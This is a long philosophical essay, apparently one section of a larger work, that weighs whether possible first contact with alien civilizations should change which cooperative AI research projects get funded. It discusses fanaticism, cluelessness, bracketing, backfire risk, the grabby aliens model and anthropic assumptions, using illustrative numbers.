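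### What a project would be worth

The five premises give a rough way to value a particular project. Its added value is what it contributes at first contact, over and above its near-term value:

added value = *m* × *f* × *s* × *l* × *t*

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *m* | chance that a civilization from Earth meets another |
| *f* | chance that the meeting leads to a conflict that an agreement could have avoided |
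| *s* | stakes: how much such a conflict would destroy |
| *l* | chance that the project's influence lasts until then |
| *t* | transfer: the share of the loss that the project would prevent if its influence lasted |

Each probability in the table should be estimated on the assumption that the conditions above it hold, because the conditions may affect each other. Tomasik reports Oesterheld's suggestion that an AI in control of Earth might hurry to build stronger successors for fear of competition from aliens, without being able to check that the successors share its goals. If so, early influence is more likely to be lost in worlds where contact is likely, and multiplying two separately estimated probabilities would give too high a result.

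The first three factors describe the universe and are the same for every project, while *l* and *t* depend on the project. Suppose project A has the higher near-term value. Project B overtakes it only if B's added value exceeds A's by more than A's near-term lead. In symbols, with near-term values *n*, the condition is

*mfs* × (*l*<sub>B</sub>*t*<sub>B</sub> − *l*<sub>A</sub>*t*<sub>A</sub>) > *n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub>

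The large numbers in the first-contact argument are all in *s*, which is multiplied by the difference in brackets. If two projects would last and transfer equally well, that difference is zero, so even very high stakes would not change their ranking.

### Two projects compared

In the earlier example, research on detecting collusion (A) had a near-term score of 10 and research on incompatible demands (B) had a score of 6. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose *m* is 0.5, *f* is 0.1, and the average avoidable conflict would destroy 1,000,000 points of value on the same scale. The expected loss at first contact is then 50,000 points. If each project has one chance in 1,000 of still having an influence by then, it could affect 50 of those points in expectation. Suppose A would prevent 2% of the loss and B would prevent 14%, because two civilizations can't check each other's commitments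 in advance but have little opportunity to collude against an overseer. This adds 1 point to A and 7 to B, for totals of 11 and 13.

The table shows how the result changes when one or two of the numbers do.

| Change | Total for A | Total for B | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 13 | B |
| Chance of meeting falls to 0.3 | 10.6 | 10.2 | A |
| Chance of avoidable conflict rises to 0.2 | 12 | 20 | B |
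| Stakes ten times higher | 20 | 76 | B |
| Chance of lasting falls to 1 in 10,000 | 10.1 | 6.7 | A |
| B transfers no better than A | 11 | 7 | A |
| B transfers no better than A, stakes ten times higher | 20 | 16 | A |

Halving any of the four shared numbers has the same effect, so the result depends most on the least certain one. The chance of meeting is 0.5 and can at most double. The chance of lasting could reasonably be one in ten or one in a billion, and nobody has a good way to narrow that range. With the other numbers unchanged, B comes out ahead only if the chance of lasting is above 1 in 1,500. In this example, the chance of lasting determines whether the first-contact argument changes anything, and how well each project transfers determines which one it favours.

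The stakes are just as uncertain, because they depend partly on moral views. A suffering-focused donor who fears carried-out threats might set the stakes 100 times higher than in the example. For that donor, B is the better choice if its influence has more than a 1 in 150,000 chance of lasting. Two donors can therefore agree on every fact about aliens and AI and still fund different projects. The suffering-focused donor is betting a lot on a very small chance, which many people think is a mistake even when the multiplication is correct.

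Higher stakes also make mistakes about transfer more harmful. If project B mainly made threats more convincing, and so increased the loss by 2% instead of reducing it, its added value in the example would be −1 and its total would fall to 5. With stakes ten times higher, its added value would be −10 and its total −4, which is worse than doing nothing. A donor motivated by the high stakes therefore needs to be more confident that the transfer helps rather than harms than a donor who cares only about Earth.

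## The view that the argument is too speculative

In the last example, a suffering-focused donor should back the work on incompatible demands if its influence has more than a 1 in 150,000 chance of lasting until first contact. At that threshold, multiplying by the chance of a meeting, the chance of an avoidable conflict and the share of the loss the project would prevent gives the donor about a 1 in 21 million chance of stopping a disaster.

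Critics have different reasons for thinking that this donor is mistaken. Some don't think such a small chance should decide anything. Others doubt that anyone can tell whether the project would do good or harm at such a distance, or suspect that it would do harm. Others fear that talk of aliens will embarrass the field. An answer to one objection usually doesn't address the others.

### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

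In a thought experiment that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises in return to use magic to spare a trillion people from torture. Even if you give the promise only a one in a billion chance of being true, handing over the wallet spares 1,000 people on average, which is worth far more than a wallet. If you are more sceptical, the stranger can promise to spare more people.

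A theory of choice is fanatical if it prefers a chance of a large enough good, however tiny the chance, to a modest good that is certain. Maximizing expected value is fanatical if there is no limit to how much value an outcome can have. Many people take Pascal's mugging as proof that expected value maximization is wrong somewhere, and the first-contact argument also multiplies a small chance by a huge stake.

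The argument only partly resembles Pascal's mugging. The mugger makes up the number and profits if you believe it, so a bigger promise deserves less trust. Researchers don't make up the size of space to get grants, and other people can check the models that predict how civilizations spread. This answers the suspicion of trickery, but it won't persuade someone who objects to relying on small chances at all.

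The best argument for fanaticism uses a series of small trades. Suppose you would always accept a 1% cut in your chance of saving lives if it made the number of lives ten times larger. If you start out certain to save one life, then after 3,000 such trades you have about a 1 in 12 trillion chance of saving 10^3000 lives. Each trade looked like an improvement, so if "better than" carries over from step to step, the final gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who disagrees has to say which trade was the first bad one, or deny that "better than" carries over.

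The alternatives also have problems. One is to cap value, so that beyond some point further gains or losses hardly count. A suffering-focused donor will find this hard to accept, because it makes the torture of a billion people matter less if enough others are already suffering. Another is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold, say 1 in 1,000. But in a lottery with 2,000 tickets and 2,000 different prizes, each ticket has a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning any given prize, so this rule would treat a ticket as worthless even though it is certain to win something. More careful versions avoid this result, but Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, note that variations on the idea still produce circular rankings of options and violate statewise dominance, the principle that you should prefer an option that turns out better whatever happens.

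Both positions have problems, and the strength of the objection depends on how small the chance really is. One in 21 million is on the order of a driver's chance of dying on a five-mile trip in the United States, and people sensibly wear seat belts on such trips. But the benefit of seat belts adds up over a lifetime of trips. The benefit of a thousand research projects would add up in the same way only if the projects failed for separate reasons. They would all fail together if no other civilization is within reach, or if one upheaval erases everything that people taught early AI systems.

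If the chance of lasting is more like one in a billion, the donor does depend on fanaticism. Such a donor also needs a reason to focus on first contact rather than on acausal interaction with civilizations that nobody will ever meet, where the stakes might be even larger. But someone who uses first contact only to choose between two projects of nearly equal near-term value takes little risk, since they would lose little near-term value even if the choice turned out not to matter for first contact.

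Fanaticism also matters for the AI systems themselves. In the earlier example, a civilization gave up resources worth 30 if it saw more than a 30% chance that a threat to cause a loss of 100 was real. If the threatened loss is 30 million, by the same reasoning it gives in when the chance is more than one in a million. An AI that multiplies tiny chances by enormous harms is easy to exploit with empty threats, on Earth as well as in space, so cooperative AI research could usefully study how AIs should treat such chances.

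### When the direction is unknown

The objection from cluelessness is that a donor may have no non-arbitrary way to judge whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. This is a different problem from betting on a tiny chance, where the bettor at least knows which outcome would be a win.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the standard view, on which a single probability function represents a person's beliefs and gives every possibility an exact number. This works well for dice, but it's harder to justify putting the chance of war between two civilizations at 0.1 rather than 0.07 or 0.2. Imprecise probability instead uses the set of all probability functions that fit the evidence.

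Kollin and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in which a donor chooses between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation would save a child's life, which counts for 10, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation would grant a sick child's wish, which counts for 1. But saving lives may also affect population size, and so whether humanity depletes its resources. For future generations, depletion would count for -100 and avoiding it for 50.

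| | Resources run out | Resources last |
|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 10 − 100 = −90 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| Make-A-Wish Foundation | 1 − 100 = −99 | 1 + 50 = 51 |

Suppose the chance of depletion after a donation to Make-A-Wish is 0.3, so the donation is worth 0.3 × (−99) + 0.7 × 51 = 6. After a donation for malaria nets, the evidence is consistent with any chance of depletion from 0.3 to 0.8. The donation for nets is worth 15 if the chance is 0.3, which is more than the donation to Make-A-Wish, and −60 if the chance is 0.8, which is far less.

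Under the maximality rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability function in the set. Neither charity meets this condition, so the rule permits choosing either. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen (2021) argues that this rule, combined with the overwhelming importance of indirect effects that nobody can trace, is in tension with many priorities that effective altruists recommend.

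The same thing happens with the two research projects. Suppose nobody can say whether the work on incompatible demands would prevent 14% of the loss at first contact or add 2% to it. Its total value is then between 5 and 13, compared with 11 for the work on collusion, so maximality permits either project. If the stakes are ten times higher, the range is −4 to 76, compared with 20 for the work on collusion. Maximality still permits either project, but it no longer ranks the work on incompatible demands above doing nothing. Raising the stakes strengthened the case for this work when the probabilities were exact, but here it makes the work's value harder to judge.

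Some long-termists, who think the far-future effects of our actions matter most, reply that there are limits to how uncertain we should be. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill don't think any reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which work against AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call this unjustified confidence. They grant that we may know whether a given lock-in would be good or bad, but deny that we know which of our actions make a good one more likely. They cite the philosopher Simon Friederich, who notes that cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. There are also possibilities that nobody has thought of, and no principled way to decide how likely they are.

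This is awkward for the first-contact argument, which relies on lock-in to make early work last.

### Setting the unknown aside

Cluelessness seems to leave a donor with no reason to save a child from malaria, which few people can believe. Kollin and colleagues therefore propose "bracketing", which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. Their method divides an act's effects by beneficiary, which can be a person or a region of space and time.

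In the bottom-up version, you go through the beneficiaries one at a time, drop everyone for whom you cannot say which option is better, and add up the effects on the rest. In the charity case, you drop future generations and keep the two children, so the malaria nets come out ahead by 10 to 1.

This can go badly wrong when uncertainties cancel out. Suppose an event may or may not happen, and nobody has any idea how likely it is. The table shows what each of three people would receive.

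| | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Option B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

The total is 11 for option A and 20 for option B whatever happens, so B is clearly better. But nobody can say which option is better for the second person, or for the third. The bottom-up version ignores them both and chooses A because the first person gains one point.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a top-down version, which uses the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is clear. Here the largest group is all three people, so B wins. In the charity case, it is the two children, so the malaria nets still win. If there are several such groups, one option ranks above another only if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially 2026) defends a response built on the bottom-up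 version.

At first contact, there could easily be more than one largest group for which the comparison is clear. Suppose a project makes AI systems from Earth tougher negotiators. It is worth 6 to people in the near term, between 10 and 20 to their descendants who meet aliens, and between −20 and −10 to the aliens, and the last two amounts vary independently. The total is anywhere from −4 to 16, so the overall comparison is unclear. Near-term people and their descendants together clearly gain, while near-term people and the aliens together clearly lose. Adding the remaining party to either pair makes the comparison unclear, so both pairs are largest groups. Their verdicts conflict, so top-down bracketing gives no advice.

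### Rankings that go in circles

The main objection to both versions is that they can rank three options in a circle. Kollin and colleagues give an example with two people. The first receives 2 from option A, 1 from B and 0 from C, whatever happens. What the second receives depends on an event of unknown probability. If it happens, the second person receives 2 from A, 20 from B and 10 from C. If it doesn't, they receive 10, 2 and 20.

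Nobody can say whether A or B is better for the second person, so the comparison depends on which is better for the first person, and A is better than B. For the same reason, B is better than C. But C gives the second person more than A in either case, by enough to outweigh the first person's loss, so C is better than A.

A trader could exploit someone who ranks options in this way. Suppose you hold A and expect an offer to swap it for B and, if you refuse, an offer to swap it for C. You would take C over A at the end, so you expect to take B before that. Now the trader offers you a slightly worse version of A in a deal that ends the trading. You prefer it to B, which you expect to end up with otherwise, so you accept, even though you could have kept A.

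Kollin and colleagues answer that bracketing should apply only to plans that pass a more basic test. A plan fails if at any point it has you choose something clearly worse, counting everybody, than another workable plan still open to you. The plans of accepting the worse A and of keeping A to the end both fail, because you could hold out for C, which has a higher total whatever happens. Only the plans that end in B or C remain. Bracketing chooses B, and the trader gains nothing.

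Kollin and colleagues also say that their ranking can mean "should be chosen over" instead of "better than", so it need not obey the logic of "better than". If all three options are on offer at once, a suitable rule can permit any of them. These replies succeed against the trader, but a funder choosing among many projects may learn only that several are permissible. They also acknowledge that their method may undervalue gathering information that would change what one sets aside, which is a serious gap for a young research field.

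They conclude that bracketing favours near-term aims, because people are generally more clueless about the far future. The two research projects would then keep their near-term scores of 10 and 6, and the work on collusion would come first.

This criticism comes from inside the suffering-focused community. Kollin is at Stockholm University and did part of the work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where the three co-authors worked when the paper appeared. Clifton also wrote the research agenda on conflict between AI systems that helped found the field. The Center has not given up on bargaining research. On its *Research* page, it lists plans for 2027 and says it wants interventions that look beneficial even after allowing for deep uncertainty about the long-term future.

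Bracketing could also exclude some of the near-term reasons for cooperative AI research. A tool that stops trading agents from colluding has fairly clear effects on customers. But if the reason for funding the research is to help humanity avoid losing control of AI, the benefit depends on a long chain of events, and a strict critic could set that aside too.

### How vague should beliefs be?

A donor can also reject the premises that lead to cluelessness. Adam Elga, for example, argued against imprecise probabilities with a pair of bets. On the first, you lose $10 if some claim is true and win $15 if it is false. On the second, you win $15 if the claim is true and lose $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees you $5. But if you think the chance that the claim is true could be anything from 0.1 to 0.8, you can't say whether either bet is good on its own, so you may refuse both and miss the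 $5. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has not established his case.

Whoever is right about this, funders can learn from the bets that funding two projects could be safe even if neither is safe alone. For example, work on inspecting commitments might do good under some conditions at first contact and harm under others, while a second project might do good where the first does harm, and harm where the first does good.

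Magnus Vinding, who writes on reducing suffering, accepts vague beliefs but rejects the maximality rule. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), he imagines a group of beings who face lifelong torture. You can do nothing, or take an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing because the action might add that nanosecond. Slight evidence ruling out the nanosecond would make acting obligatory.

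Vinding thinks that justification comes in degrees, so one option can be much better supported than another without being better on every probability function. One simple measure, which Vinding offers only as an example, compares the midpoints of the ranges, and it gives answers where maximality doesn't. The work on incompatible demands had a range from 5 to 13, with a midpoint of 9, so the work on collusion, worth 11, comes out slightly ahead. With stakes ten times higher, the midpoint is 36 and the work on collusion is worth only 20, so the work on incompatible demands comes out ahead.

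The essay shared second place in a competition for critiques of cluelessness. According to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, the competition drew 76 entries, and the judges were Mogensen, Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni, another of the bracketing paper's authors. One judge commented that adding the same consequence to both options can reverse the midpoint rule's verdict. Vinding replied that this may be reasonable when that consequence is uncertain.

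Another judge raised a more damaging worry for the first-contact argument. If the possible harm is as vague as the possible benefit, there may be no reason to think the work could do more good than harm. Suppose the effect of the work on incompatible demands at first contact could be anywhere from -7 to +7. The midpoint is then zero, and raising the stakes doesn't change that. Vinding's approach therefore helps the first-contact argument only if there is better evidence for benefit than for harm. He himself argues for building up the capacity to reduce suffering later, and he thinks the evidence for some forms of this is clearly stronger than the evidence against them.

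### Acting well without knowing

Vinding has also argued that people who want to reduce suffering would still have guidance even if cluelessness were true. Someone might be 95% convinced that all consequences count equally, and give 5% weight to a view that counts only consequences we can realistically assess. If the first view offers no guidance, they can act on the second. In one of Vinding's illustrative models, which discounts the future and assumes steady population growth, 99% of the value we can influence lies within the next 700 years. In another, which allows for expansion into space, virtually all of it lies within 10,000 years.

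This works if a clueless view counts as an abstention. If the donor instead averages the two views, the clueless view's enormous range of possible values will overwhelm the other view, and the result will again be unclear. Treating the clueless view as an abstention seems reasonable to me, since a view that cannot rank two options gives no reason to object to using another view to choose between them.

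Vinding's *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* adds a reply that doesn't depend on consequences across all time. A general who could stop soldiers from torturing prisoners should do so, even if nobody can predict the effects centuries later, because that is what a compassionate person would do. Virtue can also take account of numbers, since saving 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive is more compassionate than saving 10.

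These replies give the first-contact argument little support, because models of expanding civilizations put first contact far later than 10,000 years from now. The virtue approach supports it slightly more, since a decent person who builds an AI would not want it to threaten anybody with torture, whoever they are. But it gives us no way to judge whether research on commitments prevents more threats than other research.

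### Work that makes things worse

The objection from backfire differs from cluelessness, which is a lack of grounds for judgment, because it identifies particular ways the work could do harm. The most obvious is that research on commitment also helps with making threats, so it could help a ruthless civilization as well as a decent one. If an AI from Earth became better at coercion, the victims might be aliens, whom cooperative AI research is also supposed to help.

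Even research that only makes conflict less destructive could backfire. In the earlier example, two AIs divided 100 units, and if both demanded 60, they fought and each ended up with 20. Demanding 60 was the better choice whenever the chance *q* that the other side also demanded 60 was below 1/3. Suppose research reduces the damage from fighting, so that each side keeps 35 instead. Demanding 60 is then worth 60 − 25*q* on average, while being flexible is still worth 50 − 10*q*, so demanding 60 is better whenever *q* is below 2/3.

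If both sides make the demand at the rate where neither could do better by changing strategy, making war safer raises the share of cases that end in a fight from one in nine to four in nine. Each side then gets about 43 units on average, down from about 47.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying a version of this problem. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The Center lists reasons an agent might still refuse one, including the incentive to demand more. It also criticizes the assumption, used in the calculation above, that bargainers settle into a stable pattern of play. Two civilizations meeting for the first time would have had no chance to do so, so the figures show only that backfire is possible.

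A mistake of this kind would also be harder to correct at first contact than on Earth. If a new kind of contract between software agents leads to extortion, companies and regulators can see the damage and change the rules. If a flaw appeared only when civilizations met, nobody would have earlier failures to learn from.

The usual reply is that doing no research isn't safe either. Companies will probably build AI systems that can make binding commitments whether or not anyone studies the dangers, because the ability is commercially useful. The fair comparison is therefore between systems whose designers understood how commitments go wrong and systems whose designers didn't. This reply is a good defense of research into which commitments to avoid, but a weaker defense of research that mainly makes commitments more powerful.

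The more harm a project would do if it backfired, the less likely backfire must be for the project to be worthwhile. In the example, the work on incompatible demands added 7 points at first contact if it helped and subtracted 1 if it backfired, so its effect on first contact makes it worth doing if the chance that it helps is above one in eight. If the harm were as large as the benefit, that chance would have to be above one half.

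In an essay on pausing AI development, Vinding reports that Brian Tomasik puts a 52% probability on the claim that AI under human control would cause less suffering in expectation than uncontrolled AI. A probability this close to one half leaves little expected value. If the gain and the loss would each be 100 points, human control is worth 52 − 48 = 4 points on average. Somebody whose probability ranged from 45% to 60% would get anything from −10 to 20, and would be clueless about whether human control is better. This matters for the first-contact argument because the research it recommends is often meant to help a human-led civilization bargain. For a suffering-focused donor, the odds that this civilization should be the one bargaining are close to even.

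The risk of backfire is therefore a reason to choose projects carefully, and would be a reason to stop altogether only if every project were equally risky. Teaching an AI to recognize an extortion attempt seems less likely to backfire than teaching it to make unbreakable commitments, though even a good defence can encourage an AI to start fights it expects to survive.

### The embarrassment of aliens

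The complaint about credibility is that talk of aliens may put off researchers and officials. It concerns what supporters say in public, so it could be right even if the first-contact argument is sound.

Nobody seems to have tested whether talk of first contact harms cooperative AI research. No survey, experiment or documented case appears to show that it has lost the field a grant or a recruit, and there is equally little evidence that it does no harm. The field's founding documents make their case without appealing to aliens, so outsiders may never have had the chance to react to the argument.

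Vinding's career is a small piece of evidence here. He has published *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures*, which argues for taking seriously the hypothesis that some UFOs are extraterrestrial, and his essay on cluelessness still shared second place. But all three judges work on cluelessness, and two of them wrote the bracketing paper, so they are used to strange hypotheses. An outsider, such as a civil servant, might react differently.

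Even a small loss of trust could matter. If the field's near-term value is 100 points and publicity about aliens reduces it by 2%, the publicity must add more than 2 points of value in other ways to be worthwhile. A donor can avoid most of this loss by funding a project that is justified by its near-term benefits and mentioning first contact only where it affects the choice. Hiding the reason altogether would be risky, since researchers who later discovered it could feel deceived.

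A cheap, direct test would be to show each machine-learning researcher one of two descriptions of the same funding programme, identical except that only one includes a paragraph on first contact, and ask whether they would apply.

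## Whether expanding civilizations would meet and fight

In the earlier formula for a project's added value, *m* is the chance that a civilization from Earth meets another, and *f* is the chance that the meeting leads to a conflict that an agreement could have avoided. With the invented numbers used there, work on incompatible demands added more value than work on collusion only if *m* was above one third. Models of how life spreads through the universe disagree about whether it is. There is much less evidence about *f*.

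### Why humanity looks early

Hanson and colleagues begin with the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and its smallest stars will shine for trillions of years. If life can arise around those stars, most civilizations should appear long after ours.

How odd it is that we appeared so early depends on the number of "hard steps" in evolution. A hard step is a transition so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life may be one. The chance that a planet completes *n* hard steps within a time *T* grows as *T*<sup>*n*</sup>. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. The longest-lived stars last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, which by this formula multiplies the chance by 2,000<sup>6</sup>, or 64 billion billion. Medical researchers use the same formula for cancer,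 which typically needs six or seven rare mutations in one cell.

Earth's history gives a rough idea of *n*. When a planet completes its hard steps in time, they tend to be evenly spaced, however difficult each one was. Earth will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, and about 1.1 billion years remain. Gaps of 1.1 billion years would mean about four steps, and gaps of 0.4 billion years would mean twelve or thirteen. Hanson and colleagues take six as their middle estimate. With six steps, humanity is among the earliest 11% of civilizations even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is among the earliest 1%.

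Their explanation is that civilizations like ours face a deadline. If some civilizations expand quickly, visibly change the space they take over, and never give it up, then once they have filled the universe, no new civilization can arise in an unclaimed region. Any civilization that sees an empty sky must therefore have arisen before the deadline, so our early date needs no further explanation.

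The empty sky is also evidence that civilizations expand quickly. In this model, by the time a typical expanding civilization is born, others already control a third to a half of the universe. If they spread slowly, we should see their regions, most of which would look much larger than the full Moon. If they spread at close to the speed of light, the light from a region arrives only shortly before the civilization does, so there are few places from which anyone could see it coming. Speeds below a third of lightspeed fit our empty sky badly, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that expansion happens at more than half of lightspeed.

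They estimate that a civilization from Earth would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and that each civilization would end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. The table gives the time until the first meeting in two of their scenarios.

| Share of civilizations that have met another | Power of 6, half of lightspeed | Power of 12, three quarters of lightspeed |
|---|---|---|
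| 1% | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25% | 490 million years | 190 million years |
| 75% | 2.2 billion years | 880 million years |

The model assumes that such civilizations exist, but we would also see an empty sky if they did not. Planets around small stars may be barren, which would explain our early date without a deadline. Hanson and colleagues answer that this explanation works only if life has to follow a path much like Earth's. Ocean worlds, for example, avoid most of the problems that astronomers cite against small stars.

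Expanding civilizations might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that searches for galaxies whose inhabitants use most of the starlight provide evidence against "loud" civilizations but don't rule out quiet expansion by machines. Hanson and colleagues also allow for this. If we have failed to notice alien regions because they look only slightly different, the dates still constrain the model, but we can no longer infer the speed of expansion from what we see in the sky.

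None of these dates matter if humanity never expands. Hanson and colleagues leave the chance of that open, but when one of them asked on Twitter, the median answer was about 40%.

### The chance that nobody is there

The Fermi paradox is that we see no sign of other civilizations, even though the huge number of stars suggests there should be many. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from multiplying best guesses as if they were known facts.

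They illustrate this with nine invented factors, each between 0 and 0.2, that multiply to give the chance of intelligent life around a star. If you set each factor to its average, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding none is practically zero. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make intelligent life extremely rare.

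The real calculation uses the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. Astronomers know some of these fairly well, but nobody knows how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues represent that uncertainty with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. The calculation gives an average of 27 million civilizations in our galaxy but a median of 0.32, and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking into account that we have seen no aliens raises that chance to between 39% and 85%, depending on which observations are included.

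An uncertainty of 50 orders of magnitude might seem excessive. When Sandberg and colleagues instead recombined other researchers' published guesses, the chance of being alone in the observable universe fell to 10%, before accounting for the fact that we have seen no aliens. But setting the other six factors to the most life-friendly values anyone has proposed lowers the 38% only to 32%. The result depends almost entirely on how uncertain one is about the origin of life, and a single example of life can't settle that.

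These figures can't simply replace those of Hanson and colleagues. Sandberg and colleagues count civilizations that exist now, whereas our descendants could also meet one that arises a billion years from now. On the other hand, ships leaving Earth could reach only about 4.5% of the observable universe's volume, though we could meet civilizations from farther away if they expanded toward us. In a 2023 reply that Riché reproduces in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Ord said he thought it more likely than not that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect, but that the alternative was plausible enough to be worth analysing.

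### What our own existence tells us

In *Replicating and Extending the Grabby Aliens Model* (2022), Tristan Cook combined the two approaches. Cook started from a prior close to that of Sandberg and colleagues, added hard steps and expanding civilizations, and then updated on when we appeared and on the fact that we see no aliens. The answer depended on an anthropic assumption, a rule for what we should infer from our existence and our place in the universe.

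Suppose there are two possible universes that you initially consider equally likely. In the sparse one, only one civilization ever arises. In the crowded one, a thousand arise, of which 600 see an empty sky, as we do, and 400 can already see aliens.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each universe by the number of observers it contains in our situation. That makes the crowded universe 600 times as likely as the sparse one, so its probability rises to 99.8%. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) instead weights each universe by the chance that a randomly chosen civilization in it would be in our situation. That chance is 100% in the sparse universe and 60% in the crowded one, so the probability of the crowded universe falls to 37.5%.

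If planets around small, long-lived stars can support life, the lone civilization in the sparse universe could have appeared at almost any time over trillions of years. In the crowded universe, the deadline still means that every civilization appears early, so the 60% doesn't change. If the lone civilization had a 1% chance of appearing as early as we did, the probability of the crowded universe under SSA rises to 98%.

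Cook's simulations show the same pattern. Under SIA, it is almost certain that many expanding civilizations lie in the region that light leaving Earth could reach. Under SSA, there is about an 85% chance that the region contains none, contrary to Hanson and colleagues. But someone who uses SSA and is certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life should expect neighbours. A reader of Cook's post objected that this overstates the chance of advanced life around these small stars. Their planets may have more time, but they may also have less habitable space, and if life must pass several hard steps, the effect of less space compounds just as the effect of more time does.

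Philosophers disagree about SIA and SSA, and astronomical observations won't settle the disagreement. Cook also considers people who set probabilities aside and ask in which universes their choices matter most. Those who want to maximize total welfare end up acting much like believers in SIA, while those who want to maximize average welfare act more like believers in SSA.

But a believer in SIA should not put *m* close to 1. SIA favours universes with many civilizations like ours, and since we don't see any of them, most of them probably never expand. In the simulated universe that best fits our observations, about 7,000 expanding civilizations arise in a volume the size of the observable universe, but only about 2.5% of civilizations like ours expand. If that is also our chance, *m* is at most 0.025, far below the one third required for work on incompatible demands in the example. Under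 SSA, a 15% chance of neighbours and the Twitter poll's 40% chance of expansion give an *m* of 0.06. To put *m* above one third, a donor has to think both that neighbours are likely and that humanity has a good chance of expanding, but the main argument that neighbours are likely counts against our expanding.

An *m* of 0.5 now looks high. The first-contact argument can still hold, though, because a donor who thinks the stakes are higher can accept a smaller *m*.

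### What others would take

Riché's suggestion that people should worry less about human survival depends on how much of humanity's potential territory other civilizations would settle if humanity never expanded. In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025), Riché estimates 84% using Cook's simulations, or 64% using an earlier, more conservative estimate by Finnveden.

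Both figures rest on evidential decision theory, which also underlies evidential cooperation in large worlds. In this case the distant decision-makers are exact copies of us, who choose whatever we choose. Someone who takes the copies' choices into account gives more weight to universes that contain more copies, which tend to contain more civilizations of every kind. Beyond a certain point, a higher density of civilizations lowers a universe's weight, because fewer copies see an empty sky and each copy's descendants get less space.

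Someone who counts only the direct effects of an act should instead give most weight to universes where humanity's descendants can take the most, which are those without rivals. On that view, Riché's upper bounds are 50% with Cook's figures and 1% with Finnveden's. The increase from 1% to 64% thus comes from a different view about decisions, not from any new fact about aliens.

Riché obtained the 84% by measuring areas in pixels on one of Cook's charts. The figure could be higher, because another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after us and settle the same space, or lower, because resources may decay while they lie unused until others arrive.

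The figure suggests that anyone who accepts the reasoning about copies should expect that other civilizations could have reached much of the space humanity settles, so there would be a lot of space to divide among them. It does not measure the chance that they would meet or go to war.

### The frontier has to decide

The model of Hanson and colleagues doesn't cover what happens after two civilizations meet, though they say the two might fight or might keep peaceful borders. For convenience, their simulations stop each civilization where it meets another. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) makes the opposite simplification and settles every dispute by a battle. Neither choice is evidence about *f*, so the remaining guide is the theory of why rational parties fight. Two of the causes it identifies, private information and the inability to commit, depend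 on what the parties can find out and when, and distance affects both.

The table shows when each of two civilizations would learn about the other if they began to expand at the same moment from places a billion light-years apart. It ignores the expansion of the universe.

| | Expansion at half of lightspeed | Expansion at nine tenths of lightspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier first sees the other civilization | after 667 million years | after 526 million years |
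| Frontiers meet | after 1 billion years | after 556 million years |
| Home world first sees the other civilization | after 1 billion years | after 1 billion years |

If both civilizations expand at half the speed of light, the people or machines at home learn that they have a neighbour just as the frontiers meet, and their first instructions reach the border 500 million years later. At nine tenths of the speed of light, they don't learn of the neighbour until 444 million years after the meeting. If Hanson and colleagues are right about the expansion speed, the home world can't direct first contact, so those at the frontier have to bring a bargaining policy with them.

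This is the situation of the two AIs that each built a successor to demand 60 before seeing what the other had built. The important difference is that those at the frontier have between 29 million and 333 million years of notice, during which they could reconsider their opening demand. The collision happens only if they can't change their policy, or if they think they would lose territory by softening first.

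Advance notice doesn't remove private information. Observers at the frontier see their neighbour's heartland as it was hundreds of millions of years ago, and a weak neighbour has reason to pretend to be strong. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that little short of a physical visit can verify a statement made across interstellar distances. However, very old civilizations may know more about each other's power than about each other's plans. They might all have reached the same limits of technology, and anyone can count the stars in a region. Two civilizations that have known the same physics for 500 million years may have less to misjudge about each other than two states on Earth do.

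The commitment problem looks harder to escape. In the earlier example, a growing state's rival attacked because it expected a worse settlement next year. At a border in space, a civilization may be unable to see its neighbour's power growing. Suppose a fleet leaves from 100 million light-years behind the border at nine tenths of lightspeed. The light of its departure reaches the border after 100 million years, and the fleet arrives 11 million years later. Until that light arrives, the neighbours can't tell whether reinforcements are on the way. Outposts on either side are close enough to inspect each other, but an outpost can't bind its heartland to a promise the heartland hasn't heard of.

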